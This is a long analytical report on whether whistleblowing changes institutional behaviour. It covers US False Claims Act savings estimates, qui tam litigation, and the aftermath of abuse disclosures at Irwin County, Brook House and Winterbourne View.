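Nobody can observe S_f, so Leder-Luis estimated it with a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other series chosen to track the series of interest before the lawsuit. If the two diverge after the lawsuit, the gap between them is the estimated effect. Here is an invented example, in millions of dollars.

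| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year after the suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 8 | 16 | 24 | 33 |
| Treatment B | 14 | 28 | 42 | 54 |
| Two-thirds A plus one-third B | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Disputed treatment | 10 | 20 | 30 | 15 |

Spending on the mixture matches spending on the disputed treatment exactly for three years. It then reaches $40 million, while actual spending on the disputed treatment drops to $15 million, which gives a saving of $25 million.

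Spending on a fraud often grows much faster than ordinary medical spending, so it's hard to find other treatments that grew at the same pace in the same years. Leder-Luis therefore allowed the comparison series to shift forwards or backwards in time, so that a boom in 2008 could be compared with one in 2003. This assumes that billing booms follow a similar course whenever they occur. Many of the most heavily weighted treatments later turned out to involve fraud too. He considers this an advantage because he wanted to know how a fraud develops when nobody stops it.

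### Why the ratio is about 10, or 6.8, or 1.5

Dividing $18.9 billion by $1.91 billion gives a saving of about $9.90 for each dollar of settlements. Leder-Luis also reports an average of 6.8, which he gets by working out the ratio for each group and then averaging the four. The average treats every group equally, so the Botox group, with a ratio just below zero, counts as much as the outlier group. In the pooled figure a group counts in proportion to its settlements, and the outlier group accounts for almost half of those. (The published table has –0.69 for Botox, apparently a misprint, because only –0.07 fits the dollar amounts and the average of 6.8.)

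Both figures depend heavily on the outlier group, which accounts for about 92 percent of the total saving. The other three groups together saved $1.46 billion, about 1.5 times the $987 million in settlements. That is still a good return, since the government also kept most of the settlement money, but it is much smaller than the result in the abstract.

The kyphoplasty group shows why spending on substitutes must be subtracted. Spending on short hospital stays fell by $538.9 million, while outpatient spending on spinal procedures rose by $257.8 million. An estimate based only on hospital stays would have been almost twice the true saving. The whistleblowers wanted this shift to outpatient care, and Leder-Luis found no evidence that it harmed patients.

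### Tenet, from filing to settlement

Medicare pays a hospital a fixed sum for each patient with a given diagnosis, which encourages hospitals to keep costs down. It adds outlier payments so that hospitals do not turn away the most expensive patients. Before 2004, a hospital qualified for an outlier payment when a patient's cost passed a threshold calculated using the hospital's own past charges. A hospital could collect more outlier payments by manipulating those charges.

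On 4 November 2002 a False Claims Act suit accused Tenet Healthcare, a large investor-owned hospital company, of improperly obtaining Medicare outlier payments. Medicare was then spending about $500 million a month on these payments nationwide, and that amount fell by more than half after the litigation. In June 2006 Tenet paid $788 million to settle, without admitting guilt. Ten other settlements over outlier payments brought the total to $923 million.

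Tenet's payment equalled less than two months of national outlier spending at the old rate of $500 million a month. The estimated saving is much larger, in the billions, because hospitals in general stopped collecting the money and because the synthetic control keeps rising for five years after 2002 at roughly its earlier pace.

### How much of the fall did the lawsuits cause?

A change in Medicare's payment formula is a serious alternative explanation for the outlier estimate. The formula that made the manipulation possible applied only before 2004, so it went out of use about 14 months into the five-year period. If the new formula closed the loophole, hospitals would have collected less even if they did not fear lawsuits. Whistleblowers may have helped bring about the new formula, and its effect would probably last longer than fear of lawsuits. But at least part of the reduction would then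 be due to Medicare rewriting its rules, and a whistleblower whose regulator left the rules alone could not expect the same result.

Leder-Luis measured effects from the day of the first filing, when the suit was under seal and only the government was supposed to know about it. Other hospitals might have changed their billing that winter because they heard about an investigation or expected new rules, but they could not have read the complaint. Any immediate fall among hospitals that nobody had sued is therefore hard to attribute to the suit itself.

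About two months after Allergan settled the Botox cases, US regulators approved the drug for migraine, so much of what the whistleblowers had called fraud became legitimate. Spending on Botox ended up slightly above the synthetic control. Leaving Botox out would raise the average ratio to 9.1.

Leder-Luis checked the total by replacing the synthetic controls with simpler assumptions. If spending would have stayed flat without the lawsuits, they saved $5.56 billion. If it would have continued along its earlier linear trend, they saved $13.7 billion. Another version, which removed month-by-month shocks common to all the series, gave $27.6 billion. Even the lowest figure is nearly three times the settlements, so the finding of a large fall does not depend on the choice of comparison. However, the original estimate and these three would all count the effect of a new payment formula as an effect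 of the lawsuits.

He also ran placebo tests, calculating the "saving" for each comparison series as if it had been the target of a lawsuit. The fall in outlier payments was larger than every placebo result, but he names only five kinds of payment as comparisons for this group. If he used no others, outlier payments would rank first of the six by chance one time in six. The evidence is stronger for the admissions group, where the saving for each of the five largest of the seven defendants was larger than between 93 and 99 of 100 placebo results.

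All the suits that Leder-Luis studied succeeded, and they were among the largest. In his model, the expected saving from filing a suit is the saving if it succeeds multiplied by its chance of success. If a suit would save $10 million by succeeding, and had the average healthcare suit's 35.7 percent chance, its expected saving would be about $3.6 million. The programme as a whole still looks cheap, because he estimates that handling healthcare suits cost the federal government at most $108.5 million in 2018, and his lowest estimate of the saving would cover about 50 years of that cost.

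The five years also start at the filing, so much of that time can pass before the defendant settles. Tenet's five years ended in November 2007, only 17 months after it settled. Defendants that break the terms of a settlement can lose the right to bill Medicare, so they have a strong reason to behave while those terms apply. Leder-Luis has therefore shown that spending stayed down during the litigation and for a while afterwards, but not that the change was lasting.

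### The accused hospitals themselves

A national fall in spending doesn't show whether the reported organisation changed. The admissions group is better evidence, because Leder-Luis compared the hospitals that settled with hospitals in states where nobody had been a defendant. The largest defendant, Community Health Systems, settled for $98 million in 2014 over conduct at 119 hospitals. Its inpatient spending fell by an estimated $693.2 million relative to the comparison hospitals over the five years, and its outpatient spending did not rise to offset the fall.

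Leder-Luis cites three other studies of enforcement under the Act. Heese (2018) used broad measures of overbilling and found that hospitals the government had prosecuted were less likely to overbill. Howard and Desai (2020) found that investigations reduced the number of angioplasties (procedures to widen narrowed heart arteries) at the hospitals under investigation. Howard and McCarthy (2021) found that enforcement reduced the overuse of implanted heart devices.

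These studies of heart procedures come closest to measuring the abuse of patients, since an unnecessary operation injures someone as well as costing money. But a fall in the number of procedures is an improvement only if the procedures avoided were unnecessary. A cardiologist who is afraid of investigators might also refuse a patient who needs the operation, which would lower the count too. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need medical records or data on patient outcomes.

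Researchers can study hospital billing before and after a lawsuit because a hospital must send Medicare a claim to be paid for an angioplasty, whether or not the procedure was justified. There is no such record when a guard beats a detainee, so we can't use the billing estimates to judge, even roughly, how far abuse falls after a disclosure.

### The threat of a report

Laws that reward whistleblowers might also prevent misconduct at organisations where nobody has reported anything. Lee examined this for accounting fraud in a University of Chicago thesis, and Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* describes the results.

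Several US states have passed their own False Claims Acts, at different times, that allow private suits. If a company commits accounting fraud and a state's pension fund owns its shares, the state loses money, and a whistleblower can sue under that state's law wherever the company is based. A company's exposure to such suits therefore changed when a state passed a law or when a pension fund bought or sold the company's shares. Lee used these changes to compare the same company when it was more and less exposed.

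Exposure reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7 percent. If this is a proportion of the original risk, 93 companies would commit fraud for every 100 that would have done so without exposure. Audit fees also fell by 5 percent, perhaps because auditors saw less risk of being held liable for a client's fraud.

Lee then tested the SEC's reward programme, which began in 2011, using data from 2008 to 2014. The test compared companies that the state laws had not covered with a control group of companies that they already covered. The reduction was about as large. Berger and Lee (2022) later also found that a sudden rise in the risk of whistleblowing reduced accounting fraud at firms that earlier laws had not covered.

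Lee used two statistical models that use warning signs, such as inflated sales or overstated inventory, to estimate how likely a company is to be committing fraud. This was more sensible than counting detected frauds, because a law that encourages reports should lead to more discoveries even while it prevents some frauds. However, a company could learn to avoid the warning signs without becoming honest. The two groups of companies may also have differed in other ways, since pension funds do not choose their shares at random.

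A 7 percent reduction is modest next to Leder-Luis's figures, but it applies to every company the law covers, including the many that no whistleblower will ever report. The result is evidence about rewards, and it may not carry over to laws that offer only protection from retaliation, because a care worker who can expect no payment for reporting a violent colleague poses less of a threat than an accountant who might receive millions.

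### Can whistleblowers still sue?

Whistleblowers can still bring suits under the False Claims Act, but defendants are challenging these suits as unconstitutional. The most important challenge began with a suit that Clarissa Zafirov, a family doctor, filed in 2019. According to Mondaq's *Qui Tam Lives To Fight Another Day*, she alleged that her employer and others had submitted false diagnosis codes to get more money from Medicare. The government declined to join the suit.

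In September 2024 Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, a federal judge in Florida, dismissed the case. She reasoned that a whistleblower who enforces federal law in the government's name acts as an officer of the United States, and that nobody had appointed Zafirov in the way the Constitution requires. If other courts had followed her, private suits like those Leder-Luis studied would have ended.

The Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court reversed that decision on 1 September 2026. An officer must hold a continuing position established by law, and the judges held that a whistleblower with a single lawsuit does not, as National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo* explains. *What The 11th Circ.'s Qui Tam Ruling Left Unanswered* (Chenery, 2026) reports that every other federal appeals court to consider the question has reached the same conclusion.

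The court sent two related arguments back to Florida without deciding them. One is that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, so Congress cannot hand part of it to private citizens. The other is that the president must take care that the laws are faithfully executed, and cannot do this if someone else controls the case. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* mentions further challenges pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits after the September ruling. The Third Circuit case concerns a $1.64 billion award against the drug company Janssen, and the judges heard arguments on 18 March 2026, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* reports. Supreme Court justices Clarence Thomas, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett have expressed concerns about private suits, according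 to National Law Review's *The Third Circuit Joins the FCA Constitutionality Debate* (2026).

Even under the current law, the government can end a suit it never joined. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks at Ventavia, a contractor that ran three sites in Pfizer's trial of its COVID-19 vaccine. She told her supervisors, and then the US Food and Drug Administration, that the sites were breaking the trial's rules. Ventavia fired her the day she contacted the agency and resumed enrolling patients the next day. She sued in January 2021. The government left her to pursue the case alone, then intervened to have it dismissed, arguing that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would burden federal agencies with litigation.

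On 13 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal. In Willett's words, the claims under the Act "remain the Government's to control". The lower court had dismissed them without a trial on whether they were true. The government can still bring them, but Jackson cannot.

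## What changed after staff reported abuse in contracted detention centres?

Detention centres have no equivalent of Medicare's billing records, so the evidence on what follows a report of abuse comes mainly from inspections, inquiries and lawsuits. Two centres are fairly well documented. At Irwin County Detention Center in Georgia, a nurse complained in 2020, and the US government stopped holding immigrants there the following year. At Brook House, beside Gatwick Airport in England, an officer secretly filmed his colleagues in 2017. A public inquiry followed, and a different company now runs the centre. There is no good evidence of lasting improvement in staff conduct at either centre.

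### A nurse's complaint about Irwin County

The private prison company LaSalle Corrections owned the Irwin County Detention Center and held immigrants there for ICE. Dawn Wooten was a nurse at the centre. In September 2020 the advocacy group Project South sent DHS OIG a complaint based on allegations by Wooten and detainees (DHS OIG, *Medical Processes and Communication Protocols Need Improvement at Irwin County Detention Center*, 2022). They alleged poor medical care, an inadequate response to COVID-19, and retaliation against staff and detainees. They also raised concerns about how often detained women underwent intrusive gynaecological procedures.

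DHS OIG's hotline received 795 complaints that mentioned the Irwin centre between the 2017 and 2020 fiscal years, or almost four a week, many of them from detainees, former detainees and their families. Some may have arrived in the last weeks of that period, after the press took up Wooten's story. But DHS OIG began its review only in October 2020, once it had the Project South complaint and requests from Congress. The timing doesn't show whether the inspectors acted because a member of staff had backed up the detainees' allegations or because politicians were asking questions.

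### What the inspector general confirmed

DHS OIG inspected Irwin remotely because of the pandemic. Its staff interviewed officials and detainees by telephone and watched surveillance video. Outside medical experts took a virtual tour of the clinic and examined records, including those of 195 detainees who had stayed at least 180 days. The results, published in January 2022, only partly confirmed the complaint.

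| Allegation | What DHS OIG did with it |
|---|---|
| Poor medical care | Found that care generally met ICE's standards, but that 3 of 36 medical processes were inadequate |
| Poor response to COVID-19 | Found general compliance with official guidance, but inconsistent communication with staff and detainees |
| Rate of gynaecological procedures | Left it out of the inspection and referred it to its investigators |
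| Retaliation against employees | Referred it to another of its offices |

The three inadequate processes were the care of chronic illness, continuity of care, and the clinic's policies and procedures. The experts looked closely at the files of 37 detainees with chronic conditions and found problems with how those conditions were managed in 15. In some records, clinic staff had acknowledged a laboratory result without noting what it meant, what they did about it or whether they told the patient. The experts also had concerns about seven other areas, including emergency care and women's health.

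A clinic with these faults could still have "generally met" ICE's standards because those standards require that detainees have access to necessary care, which a clinic can provide while keeping poor records and following inconsistent guidance. DHS OIG also warned that Irwin held far fewer people than usual in 2020, so the clinic had a much smaller population to care for.

*OIG Report Confirms Whistleblower Claims of Wrongdoing at Irwin County Detention Center* (2022), from Government Accountability Project, the whistleblower organisation that represents Wooten, presents the findings as vindication. This is fair for the weaknesses in chronic care and in communication about COVID-19, but goes too far if readers take it to cover the gynaecological allegations, because the inspection provides no evidence on them either way. The main evidence the organisation cites for those allegations, in a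 letter to the inspector general's office (Government Accountability Project, 2022), is a separate report with first-hand testimony from 14 women who had undergone gynaecological procedures at Irwin without their full knowledge and consent.

### The contract ended before the findings came out

In May 2021 Alejandro Mayorkas, the homeland security secretary, announced that the department would stop using the Irwin detention centre as soon as possible. By 3 September ICE no longer held anyone there, and its contract with LaSalle ended on 7 October. The department's inspector general published its findings about three months later, so the department had already acted, either because of the allegations and publicity or for reasons of its own.

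The complaint probably contributed to the closure, but other things had also changed. Mayorkas had taken office that February under a new president. ICE had also been emptying its detention centres because of the pandemic, so it could give up Irwin easily. DHS OIG reported the average number of people ICE held at Irwin each month.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 344 | 533 |
| September 2020 | 100 | 336 |
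| February 2021 | 9 | 236 |
| April 2021 | 1 | 111 |
| May 2021 | 0 | 271 |

The number of women held at Irwin had already fallen by 71 percent by the month of the complaint. It then fell from 100 to 9 in five months, before the department announced anything. Moving women out was the fastest way to end whatever was happening to them in the clinic, and nobody had to establish what that was. The number of men more than doubled between April and May 2021, the month of the announcement. Until then, ICE was still using Irwin for men, though it had stopped using it for women.

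The closure also prevented most of the reforms that DHS OIG wanted. DHS OIG made five recommendations, and ICE rejected four, saying it no longer held anyone at Irwin. DHS OIG then closed those four because nobody could carry them out, so LaSalle never had to show that it could run a competent clinic for chronically ill detainees. The fifth recommendation, on communication within ICE's Atlanta office, stayed open.

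The department planned to transfer everyone it still considered necessary to detain. Whether their care improved depended on where they went. ICE's own health service treated detainees on site at about 20 centres. At roughly 148 others, local government staff or private contractors provided the care and ICE only oversaw it, as at Irwin. A transferred detainee was therefore quite likely to end up under the same arrangement with a different clinic. DHS OIG also started a separate audit of how ICE authorises surgery for detainees across all its facilities, which was the part of its response most likely to help people outside Irwin.

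Irwin also housed federal prisoners for the US Marshals Service and county inmates. Ending the ICE contract did not in itself change anything for them.

### What happened to Dawn Wooten

Wooten alleges that in July 2020, before she had gone to any authority, LaSalle reprimanded her and demoted her to part-time work without regular shifts because she had raised concerns about medical misconduct. According to the Government Accountability Project, she had received no hours by September, when she took her complaints to DHS OIG.

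LaSalle did not formally dismiss Wooten, but Government Accountability Project's *If There is Not a Change* reports that a year after her disclosure the company had still not called her for a shift. Wooten says it kept advertising for nurses during that time. This kind of treatment is harder to investigate than a dismissal because an employer that stops offering hours doesn't have to write down a reason.

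The inspector general's office had 180 days to investigate Wooten's retaliation complaint. It asked for and received several extensions, and had still not finished in October 2022, more than two years after she filed. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the department had not decided the complaint when Wooten eventually sued LaSalle, and that a LaSalle executive dismissed her allegations as malicious. The detainees had left Irwin long before any authority decided whether the company had retaliated against the nurse.

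### Warnings inside Brook House

The security company G4S ran Brook House for the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, from 2009 to 2020. The inquiry into the abuse there found that several people had raised concerns within the company before anyone went to the press (Brook House Inquiry, *Whistleblowing*).

Stacie Dean, who ran Tinsley House, G4S's other centre at Gatwick, reported two members of staff for bullying detainees. Neither seems to have faced a disciplinary investigation over it, and the outcome G4S logged did not address the complaint. Another senior employee, Ms Brown, said she had investigated and upheld complaints about bullying and racist conduct from as far back as 2012, with little or no result. The centre's director, Ben Saunders, replied that the company would have investigated any such concerns. The inquiry lacked the documents to decide which account was correct.

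Owen Syred, a welfare officer at G4S, reported a colleague's racist language in 2014. Other staff abused and harassed him for it, and G4S failed to protect him. He later saw a colleague allegedly punch a detainee in the face, but kept quiet because he expected the same treatment again.

G4S also had a whistleblowing hotline, called Speak Out. Its policy mentioned price fixing and insider trading but had no explicit instruction to report the mistreatment of detainees. Some call handlers spoke little English and had never heard of Brook House. Two managers who tried to report bullying there were told "we don't deal with that". Someone wrote "snitches" and "don't be a rat" on the Speak Out posters, and G4S left the defaced posters up for months.

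G4S logged no whistleblowing reports from Brook House between April and August 2017, the five months that the inquiry examined. Many staff saw mistreatment during that time, and the rules for detention centres required them to report it to both the manager and the home secretary. The company therefore could not have relied on its hotline to detect the mistreatment.

### The officer who went to the BBC

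Callum Tulley, a custody officer in the most junior ranks at Brook House, decided not to use any of these channels. He did not go to the custody managers above him because, he said, some of them took part in the abuse. He did not go to the senior managers because they were close to the custody managers. He went to the BBC, and filmed covertly inside Brook House between March and July 2017. The BBC broadcast the footage on *Panorama* on 4 September.

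The disclosure that exposed the abuse at Brook House went to a broadcaster, not a regulator. HM Inspectorate of Prisons, which also inspects immigration detention, visited the centre occasionally, and an Independent Monitoring Board of local volunteers visited regularly, but neither found what Tulley filmed. In *The Brook House Inquiry Report* (2023), Kate Eves, who chaired the inquiry, was not surprised by this, since staff would hide such behaviour from monitors. She was more troubled that the Home Office and G4S had relied on volunteers and infrequent inspections instead of doing proper checks of their own.

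Managers at G4S said Tulley should have used the official process. Saunders suggested that Tulley might have acted for money and had put detainees at risk. Tulley denied both, and the inquiry found his decision to go to the media reasonable. Stephen Loughton, a custody manager in 2017, told the inquiry that staff felt "let down" by Tulley. By the time Eves reported, Loughton was assistant director of Brook House.

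### What the inquiry found

The home secretary announced a statutory inquiry two years later, in November 2019, and Eves did not report until September 2023. She found credible evidence of 19 incidents in which what staff did or failed to do was "capable of amounting to" inhuman or degrading treatment. Under this cautious test, she judged only whether a court could reasonably find that the conduct breached human rights law.

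In one incident an officer put his hands around a detainee's neck and threatened to put him to sleep. Staff used inappropriate force against ten people, and humiliated two while they were trying to kill themselves. There were probably more than 19 incidents, because officers sometimes failed to switch on their body-worn cameras or to write a report after using force.

Eves also found causes that would remain even if individual officers left. Brook House had too few staff and an overstretched building, which was designed like a medium-to-high-security prison but meant to hold people for only a few days. In 2017 the Home Office had 60 more beds added, although monitors and staff had warned against this. The contract included no specific financial penalty for abusing a detainee. Philip Riley, the official in charge of detention, told the inquiry that he did not think the abuse would have happened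 if the Home Office had assigned enough staff to manage the contract.

The continued use of a banned handcuffing technique is the strongest evidence that earlier remedies had failed. In 2010 a man died after G4S officers restrained him. The authorities then withdrew approval for handcuffing seated people with their hands behind their backs, which can stop them breathing. Officers at Brook House were still doing this in 2017, although the ban had remained in place.

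### Thirty-three recommendations

Eves made 33 recommendations, most of them to the Home Office or the wider government. One was that contractors should have whistleblowing procedures written for immigration detention, with a way to report anonymously and an investigator from outside the centre.

The Conservative government replied in March 2024 with the Home Office's *Government response to the public inquiry into Brook House Immigration Removal Centre* (2024), which attributes the abuse to a "small number" of contracted staff. Eves had rejected the claim that a small minority was mainly responsible, in a passage quoted in *Public Inquiry Presentation Slides* by GDWG, a charity that supports people detained at Gatwick. The disagreement affects the remedy, because removing a few violent officers would not fix the staffing, the management or the contract. The evidence supports Eves, because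 many staff who did not hit anyone watched others do it and said nothing.

A year after her report, Eves thought the government had clearly accepted one of her 33 recommendations. This was to make sure that staff knew about the ban on handcuffing seated people behind their backs, according to The Independent's *One recommendation of Brook House mistreatment inquiry accepted, chairwoman says*. The government had rejected a 28-day limit on detention. Eves could not tell whether it had accepted or rejected 28 of the 33, according to Jersey Evening Post's *Brook House inquiry chair calls for ‘reset’ on ‘inadequate’ government response*. Home Office lawyers had argued, in documents seen by Channel 4 News, that an inquiry's recommendations are not binding.

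Labour ministers, who had taken over in July 2024, gave a very different count. Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Chelmsford asks about immigration detention review* (2025) records that Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told Parliament the government had accepted or partly accepted 30 of the 33 recommendations. It had "met and closed" 12 by October 2024 and expected to close the rest by the summer of 2025. A department can partly accept a recommendation by agreeing with its aim but declining the specific measure, which may account for some of the difference. The Home Office's deputy director for detention services chaired the group that monitored progress, so these figures are the department's assessment of itself.

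### Brook House under Serco

Another contractor, Serco, took over Brook House in May 2020, more than two and a half years after the broadcast. Eves did not fully investigate its management, but she found evidence that many of the problems of 2017 persisted. Some staff who stayed on had been promoted, and she was concerned by how little they had reflected on what had happened.

Staff began to report concerns through official channels. But when inspectors surveyed them in 2022, a sizeable minority said they would not report worries about detainees' welfare or were unsure whether they would. Only 14 percent of those who had raised concerns thought effective action had followed. Three years earlier, under G4S, all staff had told inspectors they would report inappropriate behaviour, which the Brook House Inquiry did not find credible. The less favourable answers in 2022 may therefore be more honest.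 DHS OIG's finding that Irwin's staff were generally comfortable raising concerns deserves similar caution, because those staff had just seen what happened to Wooten.

Conditions got worse between 2022 and 2024. HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Report published 18 November*, on an August 2024 inspection, found that violence and self-harm had risen and that an influx of former prisoners had made the centre unstable. Self-harm had more than doubled to 12 incidents a month, and over a third of the roughly 330 detainees said they had felt suicidal there, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Health services at ‘breaking point’ as self-harm rises at immigration centre*. Bancroft reports in *The Independent* that the monitoring board counted 28 serious incidents in 2024, up from four in 2023, and that staff used pepper spray on detainees.

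These figures don't show that staff had gone back to the abuse of 2017, because detainees may attack each other, or climb onto the safety netting in protest at slow immigration cases, even when officers treat them decently. But disorder gives staff more occasions to use force, and frightened, overstretched staff were part of the problem in 2017.

Inspectors returned to Brook House in 2025 to follow up 13 of their concerns. HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *independent review of progress at Brook House Immigration Removal Centre* (2025) reports "commendable progress" and says that violence had stopped rising, although there were still too many incidents. The centre also held 41 percent fewer people than at the 2024 inspection, 192 compared with 327, according to *HMI Prisons finds some progress but ongoing safeguarding failures at Brook House*, published by EIN, an immigration law information service.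 If each detainee were as likely as before to be involved in violence, a fall of that size would reduce a hypothetical 100 violent incidents a month to about 59, even if Serco had not improved how it ran the centre.

The most useful comparison is between the practices that Eves criticised and what monitors have found since.

| | Eves on 2017 | Later findings |
|---|---|---|
| Force by staff | Inappropriate force against ten people in five months | Slightly less force in 2025, but the total still high |
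| Time locked in cells | Excessive | Nearly 12 hours a day in 2025 |
| Protection of vulnerable people | Serious failings | Key safeguards still ineffective in 2025 |
| Reports by staff | None logged in five months | Some reports, but few staff satisfied with the response in 2022 |

The 2025 findings on force and lock-up times cover Gatwick's centres as a whole. They come from Independent Monitoring Boards, the volunteers' national organisation, which announced the Gatwick board's latest annual report in September 2026. The board also found that staff handcuffed men on almost all trips to medical appointments, and that safeguards had failed to keep children and highly vulnerable men out of detention. These safeguards rely partly on doctors, who must tell the Home Office if detention is likely to damage someone's health or if they may have been tortured. In 2023 the inquiry's medical expert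 judged about three-quarters of the torture reports he examined inadequate.

EIN reports that HM Inspectorate of Prisons found notable improvements at Brook House and several other centres in the year to March 2026, and called the treatment of detainees across the system "generally decent". But *The Independent* has obtained officers' own accounts of the force they used at Brook House, which it describes in *The chaotic conditions inside notorious detention centre housing vulnerable migrants*. Staff recorded 31 uses of force in July 2025, or about one for every six people held there, based on the inspectors' count of 192. In one case they carried a naked man into the centre under restraint. Eves had described staff forcing three naked or nearly naked men out of their cells in 2017. The accounts alone don't show whether the force in 2025 was justified.

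### Did the abuse stop?

Any mistreatment of immigration detainees by the clinic's staff at Irwin stopped when the last detainees left. This is a firmer result than anything at Brook House, but ICE achieved it by moving the detainees out, so the staff's conduct towards detainees was never tested again. The evidence doesn't show whether those detainees were treated better elsewhere.

Brook House stayed open under a new operator, with some of the same managers, so it is a better test of whether conduct can change at the same site. Lock-up times and the protection of vulnerable people, which monitors can check from timetables and files, were still poor eight years after the broadcast. Inspectors and volunteers missed the abuse that Tulley filmed, so a good report from them now would be only weak evidence that it has ended. Staff reporting colleagues and seeing action as a result would be stronger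 evidence.

There is also little sign that the case changed practice at other centres. The Independent Monitoring Boards' *Harm without accountability* (June 2026) described force and isolation as increasingly routine across UK immigration detention, although both are meant for exceptional circumstances.

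## What changed after staff reported abuse in hospitals and care homes?

Private hospitals and care homes in England answer to a stronger regulator than Irwin or Brook House did. ICE paid for Irwin's beds and arranged its inspections, and the Home Office both bought and oversaw the service at Brook House. In health and social care, the National Health Service (NHS) or a local council pays for a place, and a separate body, the CQC, decides whether the provider may operate. According to the National Audit Office's *The Care Quality Commission* (2011), the CQC could issue a warning notice, attach conditions to a provider's registration, impose a penalty of up to £4,000, prosecute for a fine of up to £50,000, or suspend or cancel the registration. Continuing to operate after a cancellation is a crime. By 2015 the CQC also published ratings.

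Despite these powers, the abuse at Winterbourne View and Whorlton Hall, two private hospitals for people with learning disabilities and autism, came to light only when the BBC filmed it. In both cases, an insider had already warned the regulator.

### Terry Bryan's email

The company Castlebeck opened Winterbourne View, a hospital near Bristol, in December 2006. It had 24 beds, and most of its patients were detained under the Mental Health Act. NHS bodies paid an average of £3,500 a week for each patient, mostly under Castlebeck's own contract, and did not press the company to explain how it spent the money. *Winterbourne View Hospital* (Flynn, 2012) reconstructs events there from the records of the company, the council, the police, the NHS and the CQC.

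Staff had reported abuse before Bryan did. In July 2010 a support worker saw a colleague hit a patient several times and then try to wrap a dirty nightdress over the patient's face. The worker reported it, the police charged the colleague, and a court convicted her. The next month another worker emailed the acting manager that the hospital had "a cultural problem". In their first week on the ward, the worker had seen staff needlessly restrain someone three or four times in a day, and slap a patient's chest during a restraint.

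Between January 2008 and May 2011 the police learned of nine incidents in which staff had allegedly harmed patients. Only one, an assault that a colleague had witnessed, led to a conviction. Eight of the nine involved physical restraint, which staff could present as part of the job.

Bryan, a senior nurse, started work at Winterbourne View on 15 August 2010. Eight weeks later he sent the acting manager a four-page email headed "I've had enough", which listed 18 concerns, according to Press Gazette. He described two members of staff restraining a patient who had only been shouting, even though she had lain down and was keeping still. Another patient cut her arm at ten in the evening, went untreated all night and needed 19 stitches the next day.

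| Date | What happened to the report |
|---|---|
| 11 October 2010 | Bryan emails the acting manager |
| 28 October | The manager forwards the email to South Gloucestershire Council |
| 29 October | The council replies that it "certainly can't be ignored" and asks questions |
| 12 and 15 November | The council tries again to arrange a meeting and get answers |
| 18 November | The council learns that Bryan has left the hospital |
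| 29 November | The council forwards the email to the CQC's inspector |
| 6 December | Bryan writes to the CQC himself |
| February 2011 | The council holds a safeguarding meeting |
| 31 May 2011 | The BBC broadcasts its film |

The CQC did not contact Bryan. The council believed that the acting manager was dealing with the email, and the CQC assumed that Castlebeck or the council was talking to him. At least three of Castlebeck's managers above the hospital or in its personnel department knew about the email, but the company did not deal with it either. (The National Audit Office has the CQC passing the information to the council in November, the reverse of Flynn's order. Flynn's version is more convincing because she gives the dates of the individual emails.)

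Bryan also wrote at a bad time, because the CQC had moved inspectors to registering providers under a new law. Its inspections and reviews fell from 4,288 in the spring quarter of 2009 to 511 in the summer quarter of 2010. Some fall was expected, because the CQC left newly registered providers alone for three months. The CQC's predecessor had found Winterbourne View in breach of regulations in December 2008 and again in March 2009, but the CQC registered it under the new law without conditions in October 2010, the month of Bryan's email.

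Bryan took his concerns to the BBC's *Panorama*. A reporter, Joe Casey, got a job as a support worker and filmed for five weeks from February 2011. According to Flynn's chronology, Casey applied for the job on 19 August 2010, four days after Bryan started and well before the email. The BBC may therefore already have been interested in the hospital, although Bryan's tip-off is usually said to have prompted the investigation. Insiders were still important to the film, because Ashleigh Fox, a newly qualified nurse whom Bryan managed, met the BBC's team in January and told them which staff were abusing which patients. Fox also says she telephoned the CQC in October 2010, but the CQC has no record of the call.

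### The hospital and the company

After *Panorama* uncovered the abuse, the CQC used powers that it had held all along. In its statement of 31 May, it said that by the day of the broadcast it had made three unannounced visits and taken steps to stop admissions, and it apologised for not acting sooner (CQC, 2011). Inspectors had considered closing the hospital urgently, but chose to keep new patients out and ensure that extra staff came in while the NHS and councils found other places for existing patients. They then moved to cancel the hospital's registration (CQC, *Report finds systemic failings at Winterbourne View*). It had failed 10 of 16 essential standards. The hospital closed on 24 June 2011, less than four weeks after the broadcast. The broadcast itself came almost six months after Bryan's letter to the CQC.

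Courts sentenced 11 Winterbourne View staff, six of them to prison, according to NHFT Libraries' *Winterbourne View failures lead to care* (2012). The outcome for the individuals who abused patients was much clearer than any that followed at Irwin or Brook House.

As at Irwin, closure ended the abuse at the site but did not settle what would happen to the people who had lived there. Flynn describes a former patient she calls Tom, who burned the clothes he had worn at Winterbourne View and became afraid of bathrooms, where staff had been cruel to him. The home he moved to could not cope with his distress, so he went on to a secure unit. His case shows that a closure can lead to a more restrictive placement, though we can't tell from it how the other patients fared.

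The disclosure had its widest direct effect on Castlebeck's other services. The CQC inspected all 23 of the company's locations and judged nearly half of them non-compliant. Patients had suffered ill-treatment at four locations. Learning Disability Today reports that two locations closed in addition to Winterbourne View.

There is less reason to think the company itself reformed. Castlebeck's internal review did not cover how its managers had responded to Bryan's email, how it staffed the hospital or why the police kept being called. Flynn concluded that nobody had yet dealt with responsibility at the top of the company. The CQC's fines were also small next to Castlebeck's income. The maximum penalty notice of £4,000 was little more than one patient's fee for one week, and even the £50,000 fine was less than the hospital's average weekly turnover of about £71,000. Only the loss of a registration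 threatened the business. The 2011 inspections covered the other sites at only one point in time, so they don't show whether any improvement lasted at those that stayed open.

### What the regulator changed

The CQC disciplined an inspector for mismanaging Bryan's concerns (HSJ's *CQC inspector disciplined over Winterbourne whistleblower failure*). It also changed its systems, which matters more because it had no reliable way to follow up such reports before. A new team logged workers' concerns and chased regional staff until the concerns were resolved. The CQC made unannounced inspections of 150 other services for people with learning disabilities, recruited about 250 more staff for inspections, and planned to visit most services at least once a year. The share of its compliance reviews that included a visit rose from 30 percent in the first half of 2010–11 to more than 90 percent a year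 later.

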